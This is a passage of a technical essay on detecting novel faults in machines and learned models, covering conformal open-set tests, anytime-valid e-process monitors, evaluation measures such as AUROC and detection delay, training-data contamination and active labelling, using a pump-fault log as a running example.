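Suppose a pump manufacturer has a log of n = 2,000 diagnosed faults from many customers, and 40 types of fault appear in it exactly once. Statisticians call these types singletons and write their number as M₁. If any one of these 40 faults had come last, it would have been of a type not yet in the log. If the order of the log is random, the chance that the next fault is of a new type is therefore about M₁/n = 40/2,000, or 2%.

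This gets around the lack of novel examples by letting faults seen once stand in for faults never seen. It has conditions that many plants cannot meet:

- The entries must be separate fault events. A single failure that lasts thirty windows would look like a type seen thirty times, and the log would contain almost no singletons.
- Somebody must have recognised the new types. If the monitor filed them under normal running, they never entered the log, and the estimate is too low.
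- There must be many types. The example pump has one recorded fault and a normal class, neither of them a singleton, so the estimate is zero.

The estimate also does not determine how many unknown types exist. Forty unrecorded types that each cause 0.05% of faults give a total of 2%, and so do 400 types at 0.005% each. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) distinguishes the total probability of unseen types from their number. It credits the Good–Toulmin estimator with the extension from unseen probability to the number of new types in a larger sample.

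### From singletons to an alarm

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, turn this estimate into a test for each new case. Their tests assume that the label is new, the opposite of the assumption behind the p-values above, so a small p-value rules novelty out.

The simplest version uses only the counts:

p_new = (M₁ + 1) / (n + 1).

For the manufacturer's log, this is 41/2,001, or 2.05%. The formula follows from adding the new fault to the log. If its type is new, the enlarged log has 41 singletons among 2,001 entries, and each entry is equally likely to be the latest one. Xie and colleagues prove that no valid, non-random p-value based only on these counts can be smaller. But this p-value is the same for every incoming fault, so it can't distinguish a familiar vibration pattern from a strange one.

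The version with features can. It uses a familiarity score g(x), which is high for familiar inputs, the reverse of a novelty score:

1. Set the 40 singletons aside and train g on the remaining 1,960 faults, whose types each appear at least twice. Xie and colleagues use the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the data are around a point with how crowded they are around its neighbours.
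2. Compute g for the new fault and for the 40 singletons.
3. Count the singletons that score at least as high as the new fault, add one and divide by n + 1.

If only five singletons look at least as familiar as the new fault, the p-value is 6/2,001, or 0.3%. A test at the 1% level then rejects the hypothesis that the fault is of a new type, which it would not do with the count-only p-value of 2.05%. Training g without the singletons keeps the comparison fair, because neither the singletons nor a fault of a new type has then influenced the score.

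A further test assumes that the type has been seen, and tries to rule that out. Its p-value must account for every number of times k that some type appears in the log. With M_{k+1} as the number of types seen exactly k + 1 times, the count-only formula for each k is

p_k = [(k + 1)M_{k+1} + k + 1] / (n + 1).

The combined value is the largest of p_k/c_k, where the weights c_k are proportional to k^(−1.6) and sum to one. The rule uses the largest ratio because the test must reject all the possibilities together.

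This test is nearly useless for a log with even one common fault. No version of p_k can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), and the weights shrink quickly as k grows. With 2,000 records and a level of 5%, the test can rule out the known types only if no type appears more than ten times.

The monitor then combines the two tests with an ordinary set of known labels, and adds a placeholder that stands for every type not yet recorded:

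| Result of the tests | Labels the monitor reports |
|---|---|
| Rules out "new" but not "seen" | Known labels only |
| Rules out "seen" but not "new" | The placeholder only |
| Any other result | Known labels and the placeholder |

If the ordinary method returns "bearing failure" and "worn seal" for the new fault, the monitor reports only those two labels when it uses the feature-based value of 0.3%. When it uses the count-only value, it also adds the placeholder, so a technician knows that the fault may be neither.

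### What the guarantee covers

Without a placeholder, a prediction set can't contain a label missing from the log, so coverage can't exceed the share of cases with labels already in the log. Xie and colleagues give an example in which the next label after 100 records has a 50% chance of being new. An ordinary method with a 90% target then covers at most 50% of cases.

Xie and colleagues prove that coverage with the placeholder is at least 1 − α. For a new fault, the set counts as correct if it contains the placeholder. The total α is the sum of the error rates permitted for the ordinary set and each of the two tests, because every miss must come from one of the three. For 90% coverage, an engineer might allow 8% for the ordinary set and 1% for each test. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that adding the rates may make the sets larger than necessary.

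The theorem gives much weaker protection against absorption than it appears to. The novelty test limits the chance that a fault is both new and ruled out as new, but not the share of new faults that the monitor misses. In the manufacturer's log, a new fault's familiarity score is equally likely to take any rank among the 41 singletons. At a level of 1%, the test rules out novelty whenever at most 19 of the other 40 score as high, which happens for 20 in 41 new faults, or 49%. Only about 2% of faults are new, so these misses make up about 1% of all faults, and the guarantee holds.

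At any level above 2.05%, the monitor would miss every new fault without breaking the guarantee. To miss fewer than one in ten, engineers would need to set the level at about 0.2%, but then the fault with a p-value of 0.3% would also get the placeholder. The example pump has no singletons, so the p-value is 1/(n + 1), or 0.001% after 100,000 windows. The test would therefore rule out novelty for every window at any level an engineer is likely to choose.

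Xie and colleagues choose the three error rates by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data to test different settings. They minimise a loss that penalises large sets and placeholders on known labels, but not missed new labels. On the manufacturer's log, minimising this loss could select a level just above 2.05%, which removes the placeholder altogether. The theorem also does not apply when the rates are chosen from the same data, although coverage held up in the experiments. If missing new labels would do serious harm, engineers should fix the level of the novelty test before they look at the data.

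### Simulated labels and faces

Xie and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, with 2,000 labelled examples, three features and a coverage target of 90%. The chance of a new label was θ/(θ + 2,000), and they raised θ from 0 to 1,000, where one label in three is new. Coverage of the ordinary sets fell below the target as new labels became more common, which is unavoidable once more than 10% of labels are new. The sets with a placeholder still met the target.

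The feature-based test needed the placeholder least often. A version that replaced the features with random numbers did only slightly better than the plain count, so the gain came from the features.

The second test used CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, and treated each person as a class. Xie and colleagues sampled 2,000 people and used between 2,000 and 6,000 labelled photographs at a time, with a target of 80%. When there were few labelled photographs, many test images showed people who had no labelled examples, and the ordinary method missed the target. The new method met it at every sample size.

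Both experiments also measured coverage separately for very rare labels, where the new method did better. But this group combined labels that appeared once with labels that had never appeared, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from recognising rare known classes and how much from adding the placeholder for new ones.

Faces are also an easier setting than a plant in one respect, because CelebA has about 20 photographs per person and no class dominates the way normal running does on the pump. The method therefore suits a log of diagnosed faults better than a raw sensor stream.

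### Keeping rare examples for training

Conformal methods usually split the labelled data at random into a part for training and a part for calibration. If 10% of the manufacturer's log goes to calibration, about four of the 40 singletons go with it, and the classifier never learns those types. Xie and colleagues instead let the chance of going to calibration depend on how often a type appears. Singletons always stay in training. An example of any other type goes to calibration with probability

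n_cal / [n(1 − M₁/n)],

where n_cal is the desired number of calibration examples. For 200 examples from the log, this is 200/1,960, or 10.2%.

The calibration examples are then no longer typical of incoming faults, because they include no singletons. Xie and colleagues correct for this by weighting the calibration examples in the p-value. For each example, they calculate how probable the same split would have been if that example had been swapped with the new fault, and they give more weight to examples with a higher probability. This restores the overall guarantee, at least when engineers choose the splitting probabilities without looking at the data. The formula above slightly violates that condition because it uses the observed M₁.

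In both experiments, selective splitting made the prediction sets considerably smaller. Xie and colleagues point out that it may also reduce coverage for rare classes. A fault with ten examples would contribute about one to calibration, so the guarantee for that fault would be based almost entirely on examples of other faults. Engineers have to choose between using the few examples of a rare fault to train the classifier and using them to measure how well it handles that fault.

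### Machines that age

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that every order of the cases is equally probable. The newest case must therefore come from the same distribution as the older ones. Gradual drift breaks this assumption.

Suppose the novelty scores of healthy windows follow a bell curve and engineers set the threshold for a false alarm rate of 1%. If wear then raises the average score by half a standard deviation, the rate rises to 3.4%, and if it raises the average by a full standard deviation, the rate rises to 9.2%. A larger calibration set doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the old distribution.

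The mix of faults also changes as pumps age. Faults caused by poor assembly tend to appear early, while corrosion takes years. A log from young pumps may contain 40 singletons, mostly early faults, which provide little evidence about faults in the tenth year. Moving pumps from fresh water to seawater could introduce several new fault types within months, and redesigning a bearing could remove an old one.

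Engineers can test the assumption by splitting the log by date. If 30 fault types appear exactly once in the first 1,000 faults, about three of the next 100 faults should be of new types. Twelve new types would be very hard to explain by chance, and the estimate would then be too low to use. A plant with only a few dozen recorded faults can't run this check precisely.

Recalibrating on recent windows keeps the false alarm rate close to its target as the machine ages. But if a fault grows slowly, its windows enter the calibration set and raise the threshold, so the monitor can stop flagging the fault. Engineers can instead weight the calibration windows if they can describe how conditions have changed. Xie and colleagues leave changing distributions, and logs that grow as the system runs, to future work.

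### Looking at every window

A false alarm rate of 1% per window is very high for a monitor that runs continuously. At one window per second, the monitor would raise about 864 false alarms a day. If windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 windows is 63%. Engineers therefore want a limit on the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, however many times the monitor checks. The share of alarms that are true also depends on how often novel cases occur.

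An e-process provides such a limit by treating the evidence as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the assumption that all is well. The gambler starts with one unit. At each step, the monitor multiplies the total by a nonnegative factor whose expected value, given everything observed so far, is at most 1 if the assumption is true. Under that assumption, the probability that the total ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. For α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 20.

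For the pump, we could assume that each window has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the novelty threshold, whatever came before. One possible bet multiplies the total by 10.9 when a window exceeds the threshold and by 0.9 when it doesn't. The expected factor is 0.01 × 10.9 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 1. Two high scores in a row at the start bring the total to 119 and trigger an alarm. But after 100 quiet windows the total has fallen to 0.00003, and it then takes six high scores in a row to trigger one. A fixed bet therefore makes the monitor slow to react to a fault that begins late.

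In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) adjust the bet as data arrive. A barrier certificate is a function B of a system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and doesn't rise on average as the system moves. If such a function exists, a system that starts in state x₀ stays safe with probability at least 1 − B(x₀). Engineers often learn B from simulated data, so it may stop being valid when real conditions differ from the simulation. The monitor tests whether the learned B still doesn't rise on average.

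At each step the monitor does the following:

1. Measure the change in the barrier value, δ = B(new state) − B(old state).
2. Multiply the evidence by 1 + λδ, where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before δ is known.
3. Raise an alarm if the evidence has reached 1/α.
4. Choose the next λ by dividing a running sum of recent changes by a running sum of their squares. Older changes count for less. If the sum of changes is negative, bet nothing.

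The monitor also limits λ to 1/B so that the evidence can't become negative. Suppose B rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and then falls back, with λ = 4 both times. The evidence is multiplied by 1.2 and then by 0.8, which leaves 0.96 of the original amount, so the passing fluctuation adds nothing. If B rises steadily, the increases in evidence compound.

The guarantee needs no calibration set and holds no matter when the monitor stops. Cao and colleagues tested it on a simple system with a valid certificate, using 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each. With α = 5%, the highest false alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. A simpler monitor that tracked only how far B had risen from its initial value reached 4.8%.

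They then disturbed another system from step 100 onward, which made its certificate invalid. The adaptive monitor's alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82% of starting states, compared with 18% for the simpler monitor. None of the disturbed runs left the safe region, although nearly half raised an alarm in the default setting. An alarm therefore means that the certificate is no longer supported, but the system may still be safe.

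When to raise the alarm is a separate choice. Cao and colleagues let the alarm boundary change over a run of fixed length. Starting with a high boundary keeps early fluctuations from triggering the alarm and preserves the guaranteed limit on false alarms, but delays detection. A lower starting boundary allows earlier detection but raises that limit, which went from 5% to 13.6% with the early-warning setting in their 400-step tests.

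One experiment tested this early-warning setting on a simulated robot arm that followed a learned control policy. The faults included rotated movement commands and a constant push on the hand, and an alarm stopped the arm. The arm left its safe workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the stop and in 19 with it. No fault-free run raised an alarm, although the formal limit for this boundary at α = 10% allows false alarms in up to 27% of runs. A constant boundary keeps that limit at 10%, but the arm then left the workspace in 22% of faulty runs, or about 40.

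Some of the remaining exits were too fast to prevent. Under the strongest push and some of the rotations, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence. A monitor that waits for repeated evidence needs a separate hard limit for faults that can do damage in a few steps.

The guarantee also covers only one run at a time, because the evidence resets to 1 at the start of each run. Unlike a robot task, which has a natural end, a pump may run for years. If engineers reset its monitor daily with α = 5%, it could raise up to 18 false alarms a year on average. They can keep the chance of any false alarm during the year to at most 5% by dividing α by 365, but this raises the alarm level from 20 to 7,300 and slows detection.

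Ageing remains a problem even with an e-process, which here assumes that each healthy window has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the novelty threshold, whatever came before. If wear gradually raises that rate to 3%, the assumption is false, and an alarm is statistically correct even though no new fault has occurred. Short disturbances, such as a lorry passing the pump house, can also violate the assumption by producing several high scores in a row.

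## Testing the monitor before relying on it

Calibrating a threshold limits false alarms but doesn't measure how many novel faults the monitor finds or how it labels the ones it misses. To estimate both, engineers have to keep some kinds of fault out of training and run them through the finished monitor.

### Choosing the test cases

For the example pump, a test could follow these steps:

1. Choose stand-ins for novel faults at several distances from the known classes. A slight imbalance in the rotor is a near novelty, and a loose sensor cable is a distant one. Keep all recordings of these conditions out of training, tuning and calibration.
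2. Include rare known faults in the test set, and split the data by failure instead of by window. Windows from the same failing bearing are nearly copies of one another, so a random split would put almost the same data in training and in the test.
3. Add healthy recordings from other pump speeds and seasons. An alarm on one of these is a false alarm, however unusual the vibration looks.
4. Fix the threshold before looking at any test results.
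5. Count each confusion separately.

If the monitored system is a learned model, the test should also include familiar inputs that the model gets wrong, because a monitor that detects novel inputs well can still be poor at detecting errors.

Engineers at a plant with several known faults can leave one fault out of the training data at a time, retrain the monitor, and treat the omitted fault as novel. The example pump has only one recorded fault, so its engineers would need recordings from other pumps or a test rig.

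The results might look like this:

| True condition | Cases | Reported normal | Reported bearing failure | Reported new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 10,000 | 9,985 | 5 | 10 |
| Bearing failure | 10 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Imbalance (near novelty) | 20 | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Loose cable (distant novelty) | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The monitor has an overall detection rate of 63% and a false alarm rate of 0.13%. These figures don't show that it reports three in ten bearing failures as new and assigns 15 of the 20 imbalances to a known class.

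### One novel input in ten thousand

Suppose a monitor processes 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are novel, and it detects 95% of novel inputs at a 5% false alarm rate. It raises 95 true alarms and 49,995 false ones, because it also flags 5% of the other 999,900 inputs. Only 0.19% of its alarms are true, or about one in 527.

In general, if ν is the share of inputs that are novel, d the detection rate and α the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

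νd / [νd + (1 − ν)α].

With ν at one in 10,000 and d at 95%, this gives:

| False alarm rate | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

If 100 in a million inputs are novel, the false alarm rate must be near 0.01% for half the alarms to be true. Published tests rarely come close to this rate. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best score tested on Krumpl and colleagues' sorting machine found 77% of novel objects. In a million inputs, that would mean 77 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

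Confirming a low false alarm rate takes a lot of healthy data. If a monitor raises no alarm in n independent healthy windows, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false alarm rate is about 3/n. Engineers need about 30,000 such alarm-free windows to support a claim that the rate is at most 0.01%.

Requiring several high scores in a row can bring the false alarm rate closer to 0.01%. If windows were independent, three consecutive healthy windows would all exceed a threshold that 5% of healthy windows exceed 0.0125% of the time, while three windows of a continuing novel fault would do so 86% of the time. But short disturbances can push several healthy windows over the threshold together, so engineers should measure the false alarm rate of the whole rule on continuous recordings. The rule also misses any novel event that lasts one or two windows.

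### What the common measures hide

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. If the scores of known and novel inputs follow bell curves of equal width, the monitor with 49,995 false alarms, which has 95% detection at a 5% false alarm rate, would have a high AUROC of 99%. Yet at a false alarm rate of 0.01%, it would find only 33% of novel inputs. If engineers raised the threshold until half the alarms were true, it would find 21 of the 100 novel inputs.

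AUROC barely reflects a monitor's performance at usable false alarm rates, because nearly all of the area under the curve comes from rates that no plant would accept. It also stays the same when novel inputs become rarer. If the monitor reports every example of a rare known fault as new, both AUROC and the overall false alarm rate hardly change.

The *false alarm rate at 95% detection* describes a single threshold, which makes it easier to interpret. But that threshold depends on the novelties in the test set, so the result can change completely with a different one. The measure also doesn't describe performance at the stricter thresholds that a plant needs. A rate of 5% would be outstanding on the long-tailed image datasets, but it would still produce more than 500 false alarms for every true one.

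A precision–recall curve shows false alarms more directly. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, and recall is the detection rate. But precision depends on the mix of cases in the test set. On the Delft pump data, where most windows were faulty, a monitor with 95% detection and a 5% false alarm rate would have a precision of 98%. In the field, with one novel input in 10,000, the same monitor would have a precision of 0.19%. Engineers should recalculate precision for the field with the formula above, using several values of ν because they don't know the true one.

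The F1 score combines precision and recall for one class:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of cases correctly assigned to the class, FP the number wrongly assigned to it, and FN the number of its cases the monitor missed. If the pump monitor finds 80 of 100 bearing failures and mislabels 100 of 99,900 normal windows as bearing failures, its F1 score is 57% for bearing failures and over 99.9% for normal running. Reporting F1 for each class reveals a problem that overall accuracy would hide.

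But F1 doesn't show how the monitor labeled the cases it missed, which is visible only in the full confusion matrix. The F1 score for bearing failures is 57% whether the monitor labels the 20 missed failures "new" or "normal", and the score for normal running differs by only 0.01 percentage points.

### When one threshold affects classes differently

An overall result can also hide large differences between known classes. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, measured these differences for several novelty scores, including a new one of their own. For each class, engineers calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every feature from the correctly classified training examples. For a new input, GHOST adds up how far its features h_d are from the means of the predicted class k, and divides the logit z_k by this sum:

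γ(x) = z_k / Σ_d (|h_d(x) − μ_k,d| / σ_k,d).

A high γ means the input looks known, so the novelty score is −γ. Each class has its own standard deviations, so an input doesn't look novel merely because its class varies widely.

The tests used networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and four collections of novel images. Rabinowitz and colleagues set one threshold for all classes so that the monitor accepted 10% of the novel images as known. For each class, they calculated the share of images that the monitor both accepted and labelled correctly. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of these shares divided by their mean) measures how much the shares differ between classes.

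They also proposed a measure that describes the monitor at one usable threshold instead of averaging over thresholds. It is the lowest share of novel images the monitor can accept while keeping 95% of the classifier's original accuracy. The table gives the range of both measures across the four collections for one of the networks.

| Score | Coefficient of variation between classes | Novel images accepted at 95% of original accuracy |
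|---|---|---|
| GHOST | 0.17 to 0.36 | 17% to 53% |
| MSP | 0.38 to 0.60 | 39% to 64% |
| Maximum logit | 0.50 to 0.68 | 39% to 64% |
| Energy | 0.68 to 0.83 | 50% to 74% |
| NNGuide | 1.16 to 2.28 | 60% to 86% |

MSP and maximum logit accept almost the same share of novel images, but maximum logit's results vary more between classes, which an overall measure would not show. NNGuide, which scales the classifier's confidence by an input's similarity to stored training examples, has the worst results here, although it led a public ranking of novelty scores on ImageNet at the time.

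*GHOST* also compares the easiest and hardest tenth of classes, ranked by the classifier's accuracy on them. As the threshold becomes stricter, MSP loses correct answers much faster on the hardest classes than on the easiest. With GHOST, both groups lose them at about the same rate.

As on the sorting machine, the ranking of monitors depends on the measure. In all eight combinations of two networks and four collections, MSP had a higher AUROC than maximum logit but missed more novel images at a 5% false alarm rate. The miss rate also depends on which novel images are used. At the same false alarm rate, GHOST missed 26% of the images in one collection and 62% in another, whose classes were deliberately close in meaning to the known ones.

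These results are for classes that are hard to recognise but not rare. Every ImageNet class has many hundreds of training images, so the results don't show how GHOST would handle a class of thirty bearing failures. GHOST has the advantage of not needing a covariance matrix. But if the features follow bell curves, a new example's total deviation will be about 4% too high on average when its class has thirty training examples, and about 15% too high when it has ten. A threshold shared by all classes would therefore still reject rare faults somewhat too often.

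### Intervals for small classes

A detection rate from a few cases is only a rough estimate. In an oil-well study, for example, a rate of 55% came from 6 detections in 11 cases. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit such a result. For an observed rate p̂ in n cases, it is

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 6 in 11 it runs from about 28% to 79%, so the monitor might miss most cases of the fault or find nearly four in five. A competing monitor that finds 9 of 11 has an interval of 52% to 95%. The two overlap so much that the test gives little basis for choosing between them.

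The simpler formula in many textbooks, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works badly for small classes. If a monitor finds all 11 cases, this formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies certainty. The Wilson interval runs from 74% to 100%.

With 60 detections in 110 cases, the interval narrows to between 45% and 64%, but only if the cases are independent. If the 110 cases are windows from 11 failures, engineers should count how many of the 11 failures the monitor found and use n = 11.

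### How long detection takes

The measures so far treat every window as a separate case, but a fault usually persists until somebody repairs it. Operators need to know how soon the first alarm comes. Tematelewo argues that daily accuracy and AUROC are therefore the wrong measures for blocked rain gauges, and counts the first alarm at each gauge instead:

- If the alarm comes after the blockage began, it is true, and the detection delay is the time between the two.
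- If it comes before the blockage, or at a working gauge, it is false.
- If no alarm comes at a blocked gauge, the blockage is a miss, and its delay runs to the end of the test.

A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but longer delays. An activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the false alarms at each threshold against the average delay. Tematelewo measures false alarms as a share of all alarms, which is one minus the precision. The table gives this share for two of his methods when 5% of the gauges are blocked and the monitor misses at most 5% of the blockages.

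| Average delay | Median rule, Oklahoma | Regression, Oklahoma | Median rule, Kenya | Regression, Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 65% | 15% | 97% | not achieved |
| 30 days | 22% | 0% | 87% | 15% |
| 60 days | 3% | 0% | 25% | 15% |
| 90 days | 0% | 0% | 20% | 7% |

The operators of the Kenyan stations' network also check their gauges against satellite data every quarter, with a delay of 90 days. Regression cuts that to 30 days if technicians accept about one unnecessary visit in seven. The median rule offers almost no improvement. Its results are also less certain, since another of Tematelewo's tables puts its delay in Kenya at 130 days when up to 20% of alarms may be false.

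The average detection delay can be misleading because it includes missed faults. If a monitor detects nine faults after 10 days each and misses a tenth fault that began 200 days before the test ended, counting the miss as a 200-day delay makes the average 29 days, although no fault took 29 days to detect. Engineers should also report the miss rate and the median delay.

Delay is also harder to measure for a pump than for these gauges. Tematelewo simulated the blockages, so he knew the day each one began. A pump's bearing wears out gradually, so two engineers could reasonably disagree by weeks about when it started to fail. They need to agree on a definition, such as the first visible crack, before they compare monitors.

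### Comparing monitors automatically

Running all these tests by hand for many scores takes a long time. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source tool that tunes and compares 19 monitors for neural networks. An engineer supplies a network, data from the known classes and an objective, such as detecting as many blurred images as possible while accepting at least 70% of images from the known classes. The tool tries different parameter settings on validation data, then tests the best setting on separate data.

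The tool reports results separately for different types of novelty. For some types, it creates the images by altering known ones, for example with noise, rotation or higher contrast. Engineers provide the images for the other types, which may contain unfamiliar objects, familiar objects in unfamiliar surroundings, or something entirely different. They have to check these images for classes the network already knows. Azeem and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign with a truck on it, which a network trained on trucks may correctly label as a truck.

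One experiment used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The table shows the AUROC of four scores, including GradNorm, which is based on the network's gradients.

| Novel images | GradNorm | Mahalanobis | Energy | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with noise | 89% | 62% | 65% | 35% |
| Digits with higher contrast | 20% | 64% | 41% | 59% |
| Digits with inverted colours | 0% | 100% | 21% | 79% |
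| Rotated digits | 79% | 69% | 61% | 39% |
| Japanese characters | 84% | 98% | 82% | 18% |

Azeem and colleagues conclude that no monitor is best for every type of novelty, and GradNorm's results illustrate this. Energy and maximum logit are nearly the same quantity, so their AUROCs should be similar, but they add up to exactly 100% in every row of the table. This suggests that the software used one of the two scores with the wrong sign. In an automated comparison, an AUROC far below 50% is a reason to check the sign before drawing any conclusion about the score.

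Tuning can also meet its objective and still produce a useless monitor. In another experiment, Azeem and colleagues tuned four monitors to detect photographs of objects while accepting at least 70% of digits. One ended up accepting only about 70%, which would mean about 300,000 false alarms in a stream of a million digits. Tuning for one type of novelty can also make a monitor worse at detecting others, so engineers should keep at least one type out of tuning.

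Azeem and colleagues report that two distance scores can differ between a CPU and a GPU, so a plant should run the final test on the hardware that will run the monitor. If the test set is small, the plant should also replace the tool's confidence intervals, which use the simpler textbook formula.

### How much testing happens in practice

Most monitoring products for learned models come with little evidence that they work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, from academic papers to monitoring vendors' websites. Of the 78 that present a method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report tests on stored data or under controlled conditions, and nine report tests in live use.

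Tool websites account for most of the 45, and they often cite how many customers use a product instead of what it detects. One vendor says that more than 4,000 teams use its product. Academic publications supply eight of the nine live evaluations. The lack of testing is more worrying because these figures cover methods that people use or sell. Naveed and colleagues left out methods that had only benchmark results and no link to real deployments, so the figures don't describe monitoring research in general.

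Existing evaluations mostly measure prediction accuracy, changes in the data, and speed. Few examine whether a monitor helped the people who received its alarms. Naveed and colleagues also point out that if the monitored model improves after an alarm, this is only indirect evidence about the monitor, because the improvement also depends on the response to the alarm.

Fifteen sources also describe badly set thresholds and alerts, which can produce so many alarms that engineers start ignoring them. Nineteen sources offer remedies, such as thresholds that adapt to the data, but Naveed and colleagues still list repeated alarms and the balance between sensitivity and false alarms as open problems.

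Another 15 sources report that the correct labels arrive late or never, so nobody can check the monitor's decisions. Sometimes the response to an alarm destroys the evidence. If operators replace a pump bearing as soon as the monitor reports a failure, they may never learn whether it would have failed. Inspecting some pumps at random, with or without an alarm, would provide a few unbiased labels. But if only one case in 10,000 is novel, a small sample will seldom contain a novel case.

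## Adding confirmed new cases to what the system knows

Once a technician confirms that a strange vibration came from an imbalance in the rotor, the imbalance stops being a novel case. It becomes a rare known fault with very few examples, and the monitor should name it the next time it appears. Getting there takes five steps:

1. Hold the flagged windows back from all training data.
2. Ask a person for labels, within a fixed budget.
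3. Decide whether several similar cases form one new class or are stray errors.
4. Add the class and retrain the classifier.
5. Recompute the novelty scores and thresholds.

A mistake at any of these steps can enter the training data, so it can last much longer than a single false alarm.

### Monitors that train on their own decisions

Updating a monitor takes the least effort when no person reviews the new data. The software adds every window that the monitor accepted as normal to the training archive and refits the model. This keeps the model current as equipment wears, but it also trains the model to treat any fault that the monitor missed as normal. Ordinary training sets have the same weakness. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) explains that engineers seldom know the anomalies in advance, so data that they assume to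 be clean often contain some.

A missed fault can be hidden even if it makes up only a small share of the archive used to refit the monitor. Suppose the pump monitor uses one feature and reports a window as new if its density falls below the value three standard deviations from the normal centre, which is exp(−4.5), or 1.1%, of the peak. If a missed fault has the same spread as normal running and makes up 1.1% of the archive, the density at the fault's centre reaches this threshold, and the refitted monitor starts to accept typical examples of the fault. In an archive of a million windows, 1.1% is about three hours of running at one window per second.

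A fault that grows slowly can escape even a monitor that updates continuously. Let the monitor keep a running average μ and update it with each window x by

μ ← μ + η(x − μ).

If the fault raises the feature by g per window, the average eventually lags the feature by g/η. With η = 1/86,400, the average has a memory of about a day, so a fault that raises the feature by one standard deviation per day stays only one standard deviation ahead of the average. A monitor with a threshold of three standard deviations then flags 2.3% of windows instead of the usual 0.3%. That share stays at 2.3% even after a month, when the feature has moved by 30 standard deviations.

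*IMPACT* (2026) describes this kind of damage in time-series data. Its experiments moved some test anomalies into the training set, at contamination rates from 2% to 10%. Detectors that treated unlabelled data as normal then learned to accept later anomalies similar to those in the training set. The paper's method estimates how much each training example influences the model and relabels suspicious examples as anomalies.

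The method in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna and Yacine, 2026) instead removes suspicious examples, without needing to know how many there are. The paper reports an average F1 gain of 11.2% across eight models and ten datasets. But on the pump, automatic cleaning could also remove healthy but unusual windows, such as those from a cold start, and the monitor would then report every cold start as new. A person therefore still needs to check some of the suspicious windows.

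### Asking for labels within a budget

In *Into the Unknown* (2020), Lukina and colleagues introduced active monitoring, in which a monitor runs alongside a neural network and refers suspicious inputs to a person. They presented it at a conference in 2021, and Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues describe it in more detail in the extended *Into the unknown* (2023).

The monitor groups the training examples of each class into clusters in feature space. For a cluster with centre c and half-width r_i along feature i, the distance of an input with features p is

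d(p) = max_i |c_i − p_i| / r_i.

If the distance to the nearest cluster of the predicted class exceeds a threshold, initially 1, the monitor reports the input. A person labels it, and the label determines the update:

| The person's label | Update, once enough such cases have arrived |
|---|---|
| A class absent from the list | Retrain the network and the monitor to include it |
| A known class, but not the predicted one | Retrain the network to improve its accuracy |
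| The predicted class | Adjust the monitor, because this was a false alarm |

By default, a new class has enough examples when it reaches 5% of the average number of training examples per class. For a pump with 100,000 training windows in two classes, that would be 2,500 labelled windows of the new imbalance fault, over 80 times as many as the bearing failure has. Plants with far more normal data than fault data need a lower threshold that doesn't depend on the size of the normal class.

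The distance formula can also waste labels on rare known faults. It sets the half-widths from the extremes of each cluster, and thirty examples seldom include the true extremes. With ten independent features, almost half of all new bearing failures would fall outside a cluster of thirty examples, compared with about 2% for a cluster of 1,000. Labels do help correct this, because engineers can see which class produces repeated false alarms and raise its threshold.

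Most labels will still go to ordinary windows. If one window in 10,000 is novel and the false alarm rate is 0.1%, 100 labels will cover about nine windows of a new fault, possibly all from the same hour. Engineers can make the labeling budget last longer by requesting one label per event instead of one per window.

The choice of cases to label also matters. If the monitor always requests labels for the highest novelty scores, windows from a loose cable can use up the labelling budget before anyone looks at a slight imbalance, and no one checks the windows that the monitor accepted. Kueffner and colleagues note that engineers can calculate the monitor's precision during use, but only from inputs that it reported and a person labelled. That precision could be perfect even if the monitor accepted a new fault as normal every day, so part of the budget should go to accepted windows.

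The framework assumes that the person can correctly label any input the monitor reports. For a pump, finding that label may mean stopping the machine and opening it.

### One new class or several stray errors

Held cases can come from one new fault, several faults or unrelated disturbances. Clustering algorithms can group similar cases before a person labels them, but common algorithms favour large classes.

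K-means, for example, places k centres so that the total squared distance from each case to its nearest centre is as small as possible. Suppose the data contain N normal windows with standard deviation σ and m windows of a new fault at distance D, and k is 2. The algorithm can give the fault its own centre or use both centres to split the normal class in half. Splitting the normal class reduces its total squared distance by (2/π)Nσ², or about 0.64Nσ², but leaves each fault window about D − 0.8σ from the nearer centre. K-means therefore separates the fault only if

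m(D − 0.8σ)² > 0.64Nσ².

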